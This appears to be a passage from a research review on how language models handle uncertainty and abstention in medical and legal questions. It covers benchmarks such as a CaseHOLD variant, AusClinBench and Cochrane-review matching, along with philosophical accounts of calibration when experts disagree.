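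A more basic problem is that "insufficient information" was not true. The questions still contained all their facts, and only the right option was missing. A model that worked out the right dose but couldn't find it on the list would have had good reason to reject "insufficient information", and might have chosen the closest dose instead. This could explain why GPT-5, the most accurate model when the right option was present, abstained only about half as often as GPT-4o-mini. The experiment shows that models often pick a wrong option with high confidence, but it doesn't cleanly measure whether they notice that the right one is missing.

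Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, used the more accurate wording, "none of the above". They replaced the right option with it in 2,382 medical questions, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Gemma4-31B-IT chose the right option in 82.3% of the original questions and "none of the above" in 65.9% of the altered ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 78.6% and 68.4%. Both models chose "none of the above" far more often than the 15.6% to 38.2% reported for "insufficient information". This fits the idea that wording matters, although the models and questions were different. Testing both wordings on the same questions would show whether it does.

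Even with this wording, the models often failed to detect that the right answer was missing. Du and colleagues found that Gemma4-31B-IT picked a wrong option in about 30% of the altered versions of questions it had originally answered correctly. A model that can pick the right answer from a list therefore won't necessarily detect when that answer is missing. It may have answered correctly the first time by choosing the most plausible option, which it can do even when every option is wrong.

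### Missing legal authority

In law, choosing the closest option can put a wrong citation into a court filing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must pick which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citing court attributed to that case. The wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other cases.

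Demir added a sixth option stating that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, chosen at random, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the sixth option became the right answer. The other 3,644 questions kept their correct holding. The test measures how often a model picks a holding when none is correct, and how often it picks the sixth option when the correct holding is listed.

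The test compared six ordinary language models with four decision models. A decision model, also called a System One model, is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option it receives instead of writing text. The probabilities an ordinary model gives to option letters, described in the previous section, are a similar kind of output. TypeSafe trained the first decision model, Jev, to give probabilities that match outcomes, and released it in September 2026. By October, a community index listed more than 170 decision models.

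The AUROC in this table is the chance that a model gives "none" a higher probability on a random question without a correct holding than on a random question with one. It is available only for the decision models.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was listed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 0.856 |
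| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0.887 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 0.726 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 37.8% | 4.2% | |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Ordinary | 61.6% | 7.0% | |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Ordinary | 65.1% | 7.7% | |
| GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary | 67.1% | 2.8% | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ordinary | 81.1% | 2.6% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 85.6% | 2.1% | |

Five of the six ordinary models picked a holding on most questions where none was right. These models are mainly small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the results don't show what the strongest models can do. Demir suggests that ordinary models abstain too little because their training and grading reward guessing.

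Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it abstained on more than a quarter of the questions that had a correct holding. A low rate of wrong picks means little by itself. Before training on the task, Qwen3-8B made even fewer (21.8%) because it chose "none" most of the time, including on 58.1% of the questions that had a correct holding.

Some of Jev's abstentions on those questions prevented wrong answers. On the original test with five options, Jev was right 78.3% of the time. The published rates imply that, where the correct holding was still listed, it was right on about 61% of the questions with six options and wrong on about 13%. If the extra option only turned answers into abstentions, Jev abstained on about 42% of the questions it would have got wrong and 22% of those it would have got right. The same calculation gives about 15% and 3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models therefore abstained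 more often when they would have been wrong, but Gemini still answered about 85% of the questions it would have got wrong.

The number of wrong picks also depends on how high the probability of "none" has to be before a model abstains. A user can change this threshold for a decision model, and lowering it reduces wrong picks but increases needless abstentions. Although pplx-decider made far more wrong picks than Jev, it had a higher AUROC, so it was better at separating questions with a correct holding from those without one and needed only a lower threshold. At a threshold where pplx-decider abstains needlessly as often as Gemini does (4.2%), it recognises 57.7% of the questions without a correct holding, compared with 62.2% for Gemini.

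Training can also improve a model's ability to recognise that the right answer is missing or unknown. After Demir trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 questions with the correct answers, its needless abstentions fell from 58.1% to 7.2% and its AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.889, so it abstained less and chose much better when to abstain. However, its wrong picks also rose, from 21.8% to 38.1%. Training on Jev's probabilities instead, without any correct answers, produced a model that behaved much like Jev and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.025.

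The main experiment did not collect stated confidence from the ordinary models, but a pilot on 1,000 questions did. In the pilot, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the questions where none was right, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

Stated confidence was still useful for ranking the answers. Treating every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention cut wrong picks to about the level Demir achieved by using a decision model to veto doubtful answers. Finding such a threshold requires a set of graded answers.

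The test covers only one way for an authority to be missing. In practice, a cited case may also have been overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist. The models may also have seen the opinions in training. When Demir showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the citation and the five holdings without the passage, it picked the right holding 74.4% of the time. But replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered the models' accuracy by at most 5.7 percentage points, so their answers didn't depend much on recognising the case.

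### Requiring two models to agree

Different models often make different mistakes, so a second model can help catch errors. Demir tested three ways of combining an ordinary model with a decision model:

- The user accepts the ordinary model's answer unless the decision model gives "none" a high probability.
- The user accepts an answer only when both models choose the same option.
- The decision model answers when it is confident enough, and the ordinary model handles the rest, which mainly saves money.

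Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation in 18.4% of all questions. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider agreed cut this to 9.4%, for about 1% more money. The price was extra work for people. The share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. (Demir measured these rates on 3,720 questions that played no part in setting any thresholds.)

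The share of correct results barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%, but it counts questions that had no correct holding as correct if the system sent them for review. About 31% of the test questions had no correct holding, and at most 9.4% of all test questions can have both lacked one and received a wrong citation. A lawyer using the two models together would therefore have received at least 35% of all questions back without a citation, compared with about 23% for Gemini alone. Where correct holdings are rarely missing, the system would have fewer wrong citations to prevent, and more of the reviews would be unnecessary.

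Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check. Demir scores each method by its total cost,

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{unnecessary reviews},$$

where $k$ is the cost of one wrong citation relative to one unnecessary review. With $k = 5$, Gemini alone costs 95.0 per 100 questions, and requiring agreement brings this down to 59.7. The two methods break even at

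$$k = \frac{12.7 - 3.0}{18.4 - 9.4} \approx 1.1,$$

so requiring agreement is better if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary check. At $k = 5$, some combined method was best for every pair of models. At $k = 10$, the best method for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person and gave wrong citations in about 2% or fewer. There is no empirical estimate of $k$ for legal research, and it surely differs between a first draft and an appellate brief.

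### Declining when an answer exists

In the cases so far, the right response was to abstain because something was missing from the question or the list of answers. Doctors and lawyers more often ask questions that have an answer, which the model may or may not know.

Du and colleagues tested this by adding an "ABSTAIN" option to the original answer options. On 2,501 medical questions, Gemma4-31B-IT chose it only 4.2% of the time. Without the extra option, its accuracy had been 80.1% on all the questions and 80.9% on those it later chose to answer. This implies an original accuracy of roughly 62% on the questions it declined. Gemma therefore declined about 8% of the questions it would have got wrong and 3% of those it would have got right. As in the legal test, it could detect its errors to some degree but very rarely acted on this.

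Jev 1.14 abstained on 4.4% of these medical questions but chose "none" on 26.2% of the legal questions that included a correct holding. How cautious a model appears can therefore depend on the subject and on the wording of the abstention or "none" option.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) covers more recent models, including some of the strongest of late 2026. It tests 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises, what doctors may bill and when patients should get vaccines. Each question has one answer that software can check exactly, and the reply form has a field for declining. A confident error here is any wrong answer given without declining, and no confidence score is used. This table gives results for seven of the models.

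| Model | Right | Declined | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.1% | 1.5% | 12.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 14.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 20.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5% | 0.7% | 47.8% |

The rate of confident errors ranged from 6.6% to 47.8% across the 28 models, mostly because accuracy varied widely. Only Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer more than 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's, but it made about half as many confident errors. GPT-6 Astra Pro declined only one question, so its very low rate of confident errors came from correct answers about the rules.

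The benchmark can't show whether the models declined the right questions, because it never made them answer the ones they declined. The instruction for declining was also ambiguous. It told models to decline instead of guessing when the current Australian rules "genuinely do not let you answer". Read literally, this covers only gaps in the rules, so a model that doesn't know a rule has no permission to decline. More models might have declined if the prompt had told them to decline when unsure.

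Two of the three models that were in both Demir's test and Epstein's behaved in nearly opposite ways in the two tests. In the legal test, Claude Haiku 5.5 was among the models least likely to say that no holding was right, but it declined the most questions about Australian rules. Mistral Small 2603 declined none of the Australian questions, but it abstained needlessly in the legal test more often than any other ordinary model. Epstein ran Haiku through a different service from most of the models, which may have affected its behaviour. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat abstention as one general trait that a single test can measure.

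Most errors came from not recalling the rule. Epstein also asked each question with the text of the relevant rule in the prompt. After setting aside declined questions and those unsuited to the comparison, models failed at least one of the two versions in 791 cases. In 684 of these (86%), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. This was the best possible case for looking things up, since the model received exactly the right text, which sometimes contained the answer word for word. In an earlier round, all ten models improved when they could search the web, reaching 84% to 95% accuracy.

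All the questions and answers are the work of one general practitioner, and nobody has independently reviewed the answer key. One key turned out to be wrong, because it used a 2017 recommendation on rheumatic fever that a newer guideline had replaced. Nineteen of the 28 models had given the current answer, and the benchmark had marked them wrong. Correcting the key moved each model's score by only 0.7 points, but differences of a few points between models deserve little weight. No clinicians have taken the test, so it is also unknown how often doctors would make the same errors. (On five further questions, where the guideline gives no directive, 82% of the answers gave one anyway.)

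The wrong answers suggest that models rarely decline because they have often learned an outdated rule that seems to answer the question. Epstein could trace the origin of 153 wrong answers from the July round. Two thirds were older Australian rules, 22% were rules from other countries, and 12% matched no known rule. On one question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 gave the previous recommendation. All 28 were right once they had the current text. Nothing in a question like this shows that the rule has changed, so looking up the current rule is a better safeguard than relying on the model to decline.

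## What calibration means when experts disagree

Looking up the current rule doesn't help when professionals dispute what the rule is. In the tax example from the first section, two appeals courts have read the same statute in opposite ways, so no text contains the answer. The measures described so far compare a model's confidence with a judgment of whether its answer was right, and on an unsettled question someone first has to decide what to base that judgment on.

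### Three possible targets

Suppose a model answers that the company may deduct the payment and states 67% confidence. The number could be a claim about any of these:

- The eventual outcome. If the dispute goes to court, the company has a 67% chance of winning. For a medical question the outcome might be the result of a later trial, and for a financial question a price.
- The distribution of expert opinion. About 67% of competent judges or tax lawyers would allow the deduction.
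- The support that present evidence gives. The statute, the cases and the arguments available today favour the deduction to a degree of 67%, whatever a court later does and however many lawyers agree.

A court can rule against the better argument, and most of a profession can be slow to accept new evidence, so an honest estimate of how a court will rule or what most experts believe can be badly wrong as an estimate of which answer is better supported.

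### The same answers under each target

In a hypothetical set of 100 legal questions, two thirds of judges favour side A on every question. One model answers A with 67% confidence throughout, and another answers A with 95% confidence.

Most tests would use the majority view as the answer key. A is then right 100 times out of 100, and the model that says 67% looks underconfident by 33 percentage points. If one randomly chosen judge decides each question instead, A is right about 67 times, so the 67% model is calibrated and the 95% model is overconfident by 28 points.

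The eventual outcome depends on who decides. With a single randomly assigned judge, A again wins about 67 times. With a panel of three, each of whom independently favours A with probability $q = 2/3$, A wins with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = \tfrac{8}{27} + \tfrac{12}{27} \approx 0.74.$$

With nine such judges it wins with probability 0.86.

| Source of the verdict | A is right | "A, 67%" | "A, 95%" |
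|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all judges | 100% | underconfident by 33 | underconfident by 5 |
| One random judge | 67% | calibrated | overconfident by 28 |
| Ruling by three random judges | 74% | underconfident by 7 | overconfident by 21 |
| Ruling by nine random judges | 86% | underconfident by 19 | overconfident by 9 |
| Support in the authorities | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The entries in the last row are unknown because counting judges doesn't measure the strength of the arguments. If the judges who favour B have all overlooked a binding precedent, 95% may be about right. If both sides have read everything and the arguments are nearly even, 95% is far too high and 67% is probably too high.

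The rows for three and nine judges are only rough guides to real courts, where judges hear the same arguments and persuade each other. A later section covers cases that split real appeals panels. The 100 outcomes also may not be independent. If all the questions depend on the same disputed deduction, one Supreme Court ruling makes all 100 answers right or all 100 wrong, and 67% confidence will look badly calibrated even if it was justified.

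The choice of answer key also changes which model scores better. Against the majority answer, the 95% model has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0025 compared with 0.111 for the 67% model. Against the answers of randomly chosen judges, the 67% model does better, with 0.222 compared with 0.303. A developer who trains a model on majority answers therefore rewards it for stating high confidence even when experts disagree.

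*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that expected calibration error (ECE) can be worse for a classifier that describes human opinion perfectly than for one that doesn't. The paper used about 1,500 pairs of sentences, and 100 people had judged how the two sentences in each pair were logically related. A hypothetical classifier that reported the exact vote shares always agreed with the majority, but its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, agreed with the majority only 74% of the time but had a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.14.

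### Prediction and right answers in law

Legal philosophers have long argued over what a lawyer's answer to a hard question is about. Holmes's view, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), is the easiest to score. He looks at the law as a "bad man" would, who cares nothing for morality and wants only to know when a court will make him pay or send him to jail. For this client, the law is "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", so an honest 67% means that A would win about 67 of 100 such cases. A lawyer could rarely claim certainty honestly, because Holmes thinks that judges in hard cases weigh competing social interests, often unconsciously, and that a dissent isn't simply a mistake in reasoning.

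The main objection comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A judge who asks what the law requires is not trying to predict their own decision. Hart compares a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. A player who keeps score applies the same rule rather than forecasting the scorer's ruling.

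This objection matters less for a client, who mostly wants a forecast, than for a judge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) notes that some judges have begun to use language models for legal interpretation. A forecast of their own ruling doesn't help them decide how to rule. The objection also shows a weakness in scoring models against court outcomes, since a model can apply a clear rule correctly and still be marked wrong because the court made a mistake.

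Hart distinguishes clear cases from borderline ones. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars and buses. It is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car, because general words have an "open texture" and the rule's makers never considered such cases. A judge in a borderline case has to choose, and the choice helps settle what the rule means. An honest answer from a model would therefore express high confidence that the rule covers a bus. For the toy car, it would describe the law as unsettled and offer what Hart calls "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". A percentage attached to that prediction is the chance that courts will rule a certain way. It can't be the chance that the model has found the existing answer, because on Hart's view there may not be one.

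Dworkin (1978) argues in *No Right Answer?* that disagreement over a legal question does not show that it has no right answer. In his example, a statute makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. The community and the legislators are divided over whether that makes it sacrilegious, but lawyers still treat a contract as either valid or not valid. People also disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, and nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter. For Dworkin, the right legal answer is the one that fits better with the political theory that best justifies established law, and he thinks the two answers will very rarely fit equally well in a developed legal system.

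On this view, 67% is the probability that A is the right answer. A model could honestly state 95% while a third of judges disagreed, if there were good reason to think those judges were wrong. Some of the tax lawyers in the first section seem to reason similarly when they hold that one of two opposite positions must always be more likely than not.

The objection Dworkin considers most influential is that a legal claim can't be true if reasonable lawyers still disagree about it once they know every physical fact and every fact about what people did and thought. Dworkin replies that this follows only if there are no other kinds of fact. If slavery is unjust in itself, and not merely because people think so, then moral facts exist and could make one legal answer right. Even if he is right, calibration still can't be measured, because whoever writes the answer key has to choose between the disputed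 answers, and that choice has no more authority than another lawyer's opinion.

*Dworkin, Hart and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective* (1979) suggests that the two philosophers are partly answering different questions. Dworkin takes a judge's position inside a legal system and asks what rights a person has, while Hart describes the system from outside. Similarly, a user may ask a model to take a side ("Is this contract valid?") or to describe the dispute ("Is the law on this point settled?").

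### Clinical equipoise in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when they enrol patients in a trial that assigns one of two treatments at random. They are supposed to offer the best treatment they know of, so many ethicists held that a doctor must be unsure which of the two is better. This uncertainty is called equipoise.

Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, distinguishes two kinds of equipoise. In theoretical equipoise, the evidence for treatments A and B is exactly balanced. This balance almost never lasts, because any new result or even a hunch tips it. In clinical equipoise, expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, and each side accepts that the other has some evidence. A doctor can firmly prefer B and still accept that equally competent colleagues prefer A. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) likewise contrasts a physician's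 own uncertainty with disagreement in the expert community.

To be honest about a disputed question, a model should report both its own confidence and how divided the experts are. It might say that B is probably better, with 80% confidence, and that specialists are about evenly split. These statements are compatible because the 80% describes the model's reading of the evidence, while the split describes opinion in the profession. Freedman thinks a doctor may be obliged to tell the patient about a firm preference if it rests on more than a hunch, and should add that others don't share it. By the same standard, a model that gives 80% without showing its evidence offers little more than a hunch.

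The main objection to clinical equipoise concerns the ethics of trials. In the debate *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017), Rid and Miller argue that research differs from treatment and shouldn't have to meet the standards of ordinary care. Even if they are right, a doctor's own view is still distinct from the spread of expert opinion.

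A profession can also treat a question as open after the evidence has largely answered it, and this problem matters more for calibration. On the other side of the debate, Hey, London and Weijer cite a review of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The estimate of its effect had stabilised after 12 trials, but researchers ran 64. A model that treated the question as being as open as it appeared during the later trials would have understated what the evidence already showed.

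### Knight on risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), reserved "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. A bank with records of 10,000 similar loans can measure the share that will default, as long as conditions stay the same. Nobody has comparable records for whether a new kind of digital money will replace bank deposits by 2045. On Knight's view, a model can justifiably give a percentage for the loans, but for the digital money it should state that there is no basis for one, or at most give a wide range.

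The usual objection to "nobody can know" is that people have to act anyway, and their actions imply a probability. An investor who will pay at most 67 pence for a ticket worth £1 if an event happens is treating the event as 67% likely. Forecasts of one-off events can also be checked as a group, because the events a forecaster rates 67% likely can happen about 67% of the time even if no two are alike. This objection is strong, and it makes "nobody can know" a poor excuse for refusing to give any number.

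But a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Daniel Ellsberg made a thought experiment about this famous in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The natural estimate for red is 50% in both cases, since there is no reason to expect either colour, yet people generally prefer to bet on the first urn. Similarly, "67%" could come from 1,000 comparable rulings or from a guess about a new statute. Both figures could prove equally well calibrated, but the second should change much more when a new case appears. A probability is more useful when it is reported with the evidence behind it and how easily new evidence would change it.

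### Scoring against a spread of answers

Researchers can keep expert disagreement in the answer key by using soft labels. A soft label for the legal example records 67% for A and 33% for B, where an ordinary label records only A. One way to score a model against it is the log loss:

$$L = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln p_k$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of experts who choose answer $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the experts' shares, so this is a proper scoring rule. The loss is 0.64 for "A, 67%" and 1.03 for "A, 95%". If the answers were scored against the majority label, the losses would be 0.41 and 0.05.

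Correcting a model's confidence with majority labels can make it more overconfident about items whose labels are split. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, using an artificial data set in which some items had a 70/30 split between two labels. They adjusted a classifier's temperature to fit the majority labels. The chosen temperature was 0.62, which raised the classifier's confidence because it is below 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against randomly drawn labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

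In tests by Tao and colleagues, using one randomly drawn human label per item gave about the same calibration as using the full distribution of labels. A study of overall calibration may therefore not need a large panel for every question, as long as it has many questions and draws a new expert at random for each. Having one expert write the whole answer key doesn't meet this condition, because that person's habits affect every answer. The evidence for medicine is indirect, since the disagreement in the two medical image sets was simulated.

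Baan and colleagues also measure how far a model is from the experts on each question. They use half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - \pi_k|$$

The distance from the human votes is 0 for "A, 67%" and 0.28 for "A, 95%". Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE against the majority from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment corrected the model's general level of confidence but did little to match its confidence on each question to how divided people were.

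(Script concordance tests, which a later section describes, apply a similar idea to medical trainees by giving partial credit for answers that some panel members chose.)

Soft labels are noisy when panels are small, as they often are. If two thirds of all judges favour A on each of the 100 questions, panels of five would still have a majority for B on 21 of them by chance. A model that stated the true 67% would differ from the panel by 18 points on average. Baan and colleagues had 100 votes per item and built reference classifiers from samples of 20 votes to see how close a realistic match could be. A study with small panels could similarly use a second panel to estimate how much of the difference between model and panel is noise.

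The majority of experts can also be wrong. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where disagreement is genuine, the distribution of human labels is itself the ground truth. That seems reasonable for judging whether an email is polite, but it is too strong for medicine, where 90% of specialists can favour a treatment that a later trial shows to be harmful. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) has a model abstain when its probabilities are far from an estimate of the crowd's. On medical questions, this would suppress some errors, but also correct answers that most specialists do not yet accept.

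Finally, some disagreement comes from badly written questions. If a dosing question leaves out the patient's kidney function, half the doctors may assume it is normal and answer 1,000 mg, while the other half assume it is poor and answer 500 mg. A model would then score well against the soft label by giving each dose 50%, when it should have asked about kidney function. Test designers can check for this by adding the missing fact and asking the doctors again. If they now agree, the split came from the question. Careless answers can also produce misleading splits, and Baan and colleagues consider it an important challenge to distinguish such noise from real disagreement.

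### Choosing a target

The eventual outcome is the best target when an event will settle the question clearly and reasonably soon, as with most financial forecasts and many predictions of court rulings. It works less well for treatment choices, because a later trial shows which treatment does better on average but doesn't determine how a particular patient should weigh longer life against side effects. It also fails for the many legal questions that never reach a court.

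Expert opinion is a suitable standard for measuring calibration on questions that no event will settle, such as whether a treatment plan is acceptable practice or which reading of a contract most lawyers would adopt. The model should then present its probability as the share of experts who would give a particular answer. The study should score that probability against individual experts' answers or soft labels, which record how the experts were split, and never against the majority answer alone.

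Professionals often most need to know how strongly the present evidence supports a claim, especially when expert opinion may lag behind it. This is also the hardest thing to score. Researchers can ask trained raters to grade the evidence with a fixed method such as GRADE, but that still compares the model with people's opinions, though better informed ones than a general poll would collect. The resulting rating may not be a probability either. Under US tax rules, for example, two opposite positions can both have "substantial authority", so the support for each side doesn't have to add up to 100%.

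A study has to tell the model which target it has chosen. The question "How confident are you that your answer is correct?" is clear enough on a licensing exam. For the disputed deduction, a model could read it as a question about the next ruling, the views of tax lawyers or the strength of the legal authorities, and could honestly give a different number for each.

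## Contested medical evidence and clinical judgement

Guideline committees and systematic reviewers sometimes state that the evidence doesn't settle a medical question. Such questions are a fairly direct test of overconfidence, because a definite answer from a model goes further than these experts thought the evidence allowed. Doctors also have to judge cases with incomplete information, and tests of that skill compare models' answers with either the judgements of physician panels or the diagnosis that proved correct.

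### When the guideline gives no directive

Epstein's test of Australian clinical rules includes five questions on which the guideline gives no directive, so the correct response is to say that the evidence is insufficient. The 28 models answered these questions without seeing the guideline, and 115 of their 140 answers (82%) gave a directive.

Epstein paired each open question with a settled one on the same topic. A model got credit for a pair only if it gave no directive on the open question and a definite answer to the settled one, so it couldn't score well by declining every question. Only 23 of the 140 pairs (16%) received credit.

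The models responded, though weakly, to the difference between open and settled questions. They withheld a directive in 25 of the 140 answers to open questions (18%), compared with about 3% of answers on average across the rest of the benchmark. In 23 of those 25 cases, the same model gave a directive on the paired settled question.

The ambiguous instruction for declining doesn't explain the other 115 answers well, because even read literally, it covers these five questions. General ignorance of the field doesn't explain them well either, because all five questions are about immunisation, and models got 87.6% of the settled questions on immunisation and screening right, their best result in any of the benchmark's five domains. The models may have learned a recommendation from another country or an older edition, but not that the current Australian guideline makes none.

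Five questions from one field is a very small sample, and the 28 answers to each question are not independent. Depending on how the 25 cautious answers are spread, dropping a single question could change the 82% to anywhere from 78% to 100%. Each model answered only five open questions, which is too few to rank the models.

One doctor also decided which questions were open. Epstein first classed a sixth immunisation question as open, then reclassified it as settled partway through the testing. Nine models had already answered it, and all nine had given the answer now marked correct. If the question had stayed labelled as open, all nine would have looked overconfident.

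### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

A model that isn't shown the guideline may simply fail to recall that the guideline gives no directive. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) removed most of this problem in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They wrote 284 questions from the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion. The newest models, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Llama 4, date from April 2025.

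Each question asks whether some medical outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model had to choose one of five answers. Apart from "higher" and "lower", these were:

- "No difference", where the reviewers had reported no difference or no significant difference.
- "Uncertain effect", where the reviewers had analysed the data but found the uncertainty too great to draw a conclusion.
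- "Insufficient data", where the reviewers had found no study with enough data to analyse.

The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model performed poorly. Even the better models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". Models were also more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain.

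A typical failure occurred on a question that all 24 models got wrong, about whether schools that tested pupils daily for Covid had a different infection rate from schools that sent contacts home for ten days. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 for symptomatic infections. The interval ran from 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. The answer also left out infections without symptoms, which the question covered.

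Every model also got a question wrong about a drug for fatigue in Parkinson's disease. DeepSeek V3 answered that fatigue was lower with the drug, because the study had found a significant reduction in the drug group and a non-significant one in the placebo group. This doesn't show that the two groups differed, and the reviewers concluded that there was "no difference".

But models were sometimes too cautious. When asked whether surgical drains affect the formation of fluid-filled cysts, DeepSeek V3 found that two studies conflicted and answered "uncertain effect" instead of combining their results. The reviewers had pooled the two studies and concluded that there was no difference.

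### How far the answer key can be trusted

Some of the confusion between "uncertain effect" and "no difference" may come from the answer key. A non-significant result can mean that two treatments work about equally well, or that the studies were too small to detect a difference. Polzak and colleagues labelled both cases "no difference" whenever the reviewers had written "no significant difference", although the second is closer to "uncertain effect". Neither of their prompts defined the five answers, so a model that correctly judged the evidence to be weak could still have chosen the wrong label.

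The answer key also depends on the reviewers' wording. If they wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, which signals low certainty under GRADE, the right answer was "lower". If they wrote that they were too uncertain to judge, it was "uncertain effect". The study did not test how often a second Cochrane team would reach the same conclusions or draw the line between these two answers in the same place, so a model's 62% is hard to judge.

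The models had less information than the reviewers. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies, and the models saw only abstracts of the rest. Polzak and colleagues checked that the supplied text contained the numbers needed for the comparison, but didn't require it to contain the details that reveal bias, such as how many patients dropped out. Abstracts often omit these details. Missing text can't explain the answer about Covid testing, though, because the full text of that study was available.

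Many of the weaker models also had trouble answering in the required format. Eight of the 24 gave valid answers to fewer than 60% of the questions, and one of them, OpenBioLLM 8B, gave none. These failures lower the averages, but the tendency to avoid "uncertain effect" remained among models with more than 40% accuracy.

Polzak and colleagues describe the models as overconfident, but the study didn't collect any confidence scores. A model that considered "no difference" 45% likely and "uncertain effect" 40% likely would have given the same answer as one that was sure of "no difference". The study does show that models prefer definite conclusions when they have to choose. (Whether they register the quality of evidence internally without expressing it is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

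### Prompts that urge scepticism

Polzak and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the model it was a Cochrane review author. The model first had to summarise each study, state its design and population, and grade it on a table of evidence levels. It then answered the question from its own summaries.

Telling models to think about the quality of evidence helped the five that had done worst with the basic prompt, but it hurt several of the best, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Models also remained much less accurate on low-certainty evidence. The instruction alone therefore did not solve the problem, at least for the models of early 2025.

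The experiment is a weak test of whether better instructions would help. The table mostly ranks studies by design, so a randomised trial outranks a cohort study (which follows groups of patients without assigning treatments). Cochrane reviewers also lower their certainty for bias, imprecision and the other reasons listed in GRADE, which were the grounds for "uncertain effect" in the Covid example. A model that followed the table could have given a flawed trial a high grade. The summaries may also have omitted details that the strongest models had used when they read the studies directly. A fairer test would define the five answers, list GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty and leave the full studies in the prompt.

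In another result from the paper, DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. As evidence that models follow their sources uncritically, this is partly circular, because the researchers decided whether a source agreed by having DeepSeek V3 itself answer the question from that source alone. When a question had only one source, they were more or less asking the same model the same question twice.

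These figures are about a year and a half old, and models have improved a great deal since. Epstein's results suggest that models tested between July and October 2026 still tended to give definite answers to open questions. Those models had no studies to read, so their results can't show how a current model would grade evidence it is given.

### How a script concordance test works

Doctors more often have to judge how much a new fact matters to a suspicion they already hold, and seldom have all the evidence and a list of possible conclusions. Medical schools assess this judgement with the script concordance test. According to *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, test-takers read a short case and a hypothesis for each item, then rate how a new piece of information affects the hypothesis. Examiners compare their ratings with those of a panel of experts.

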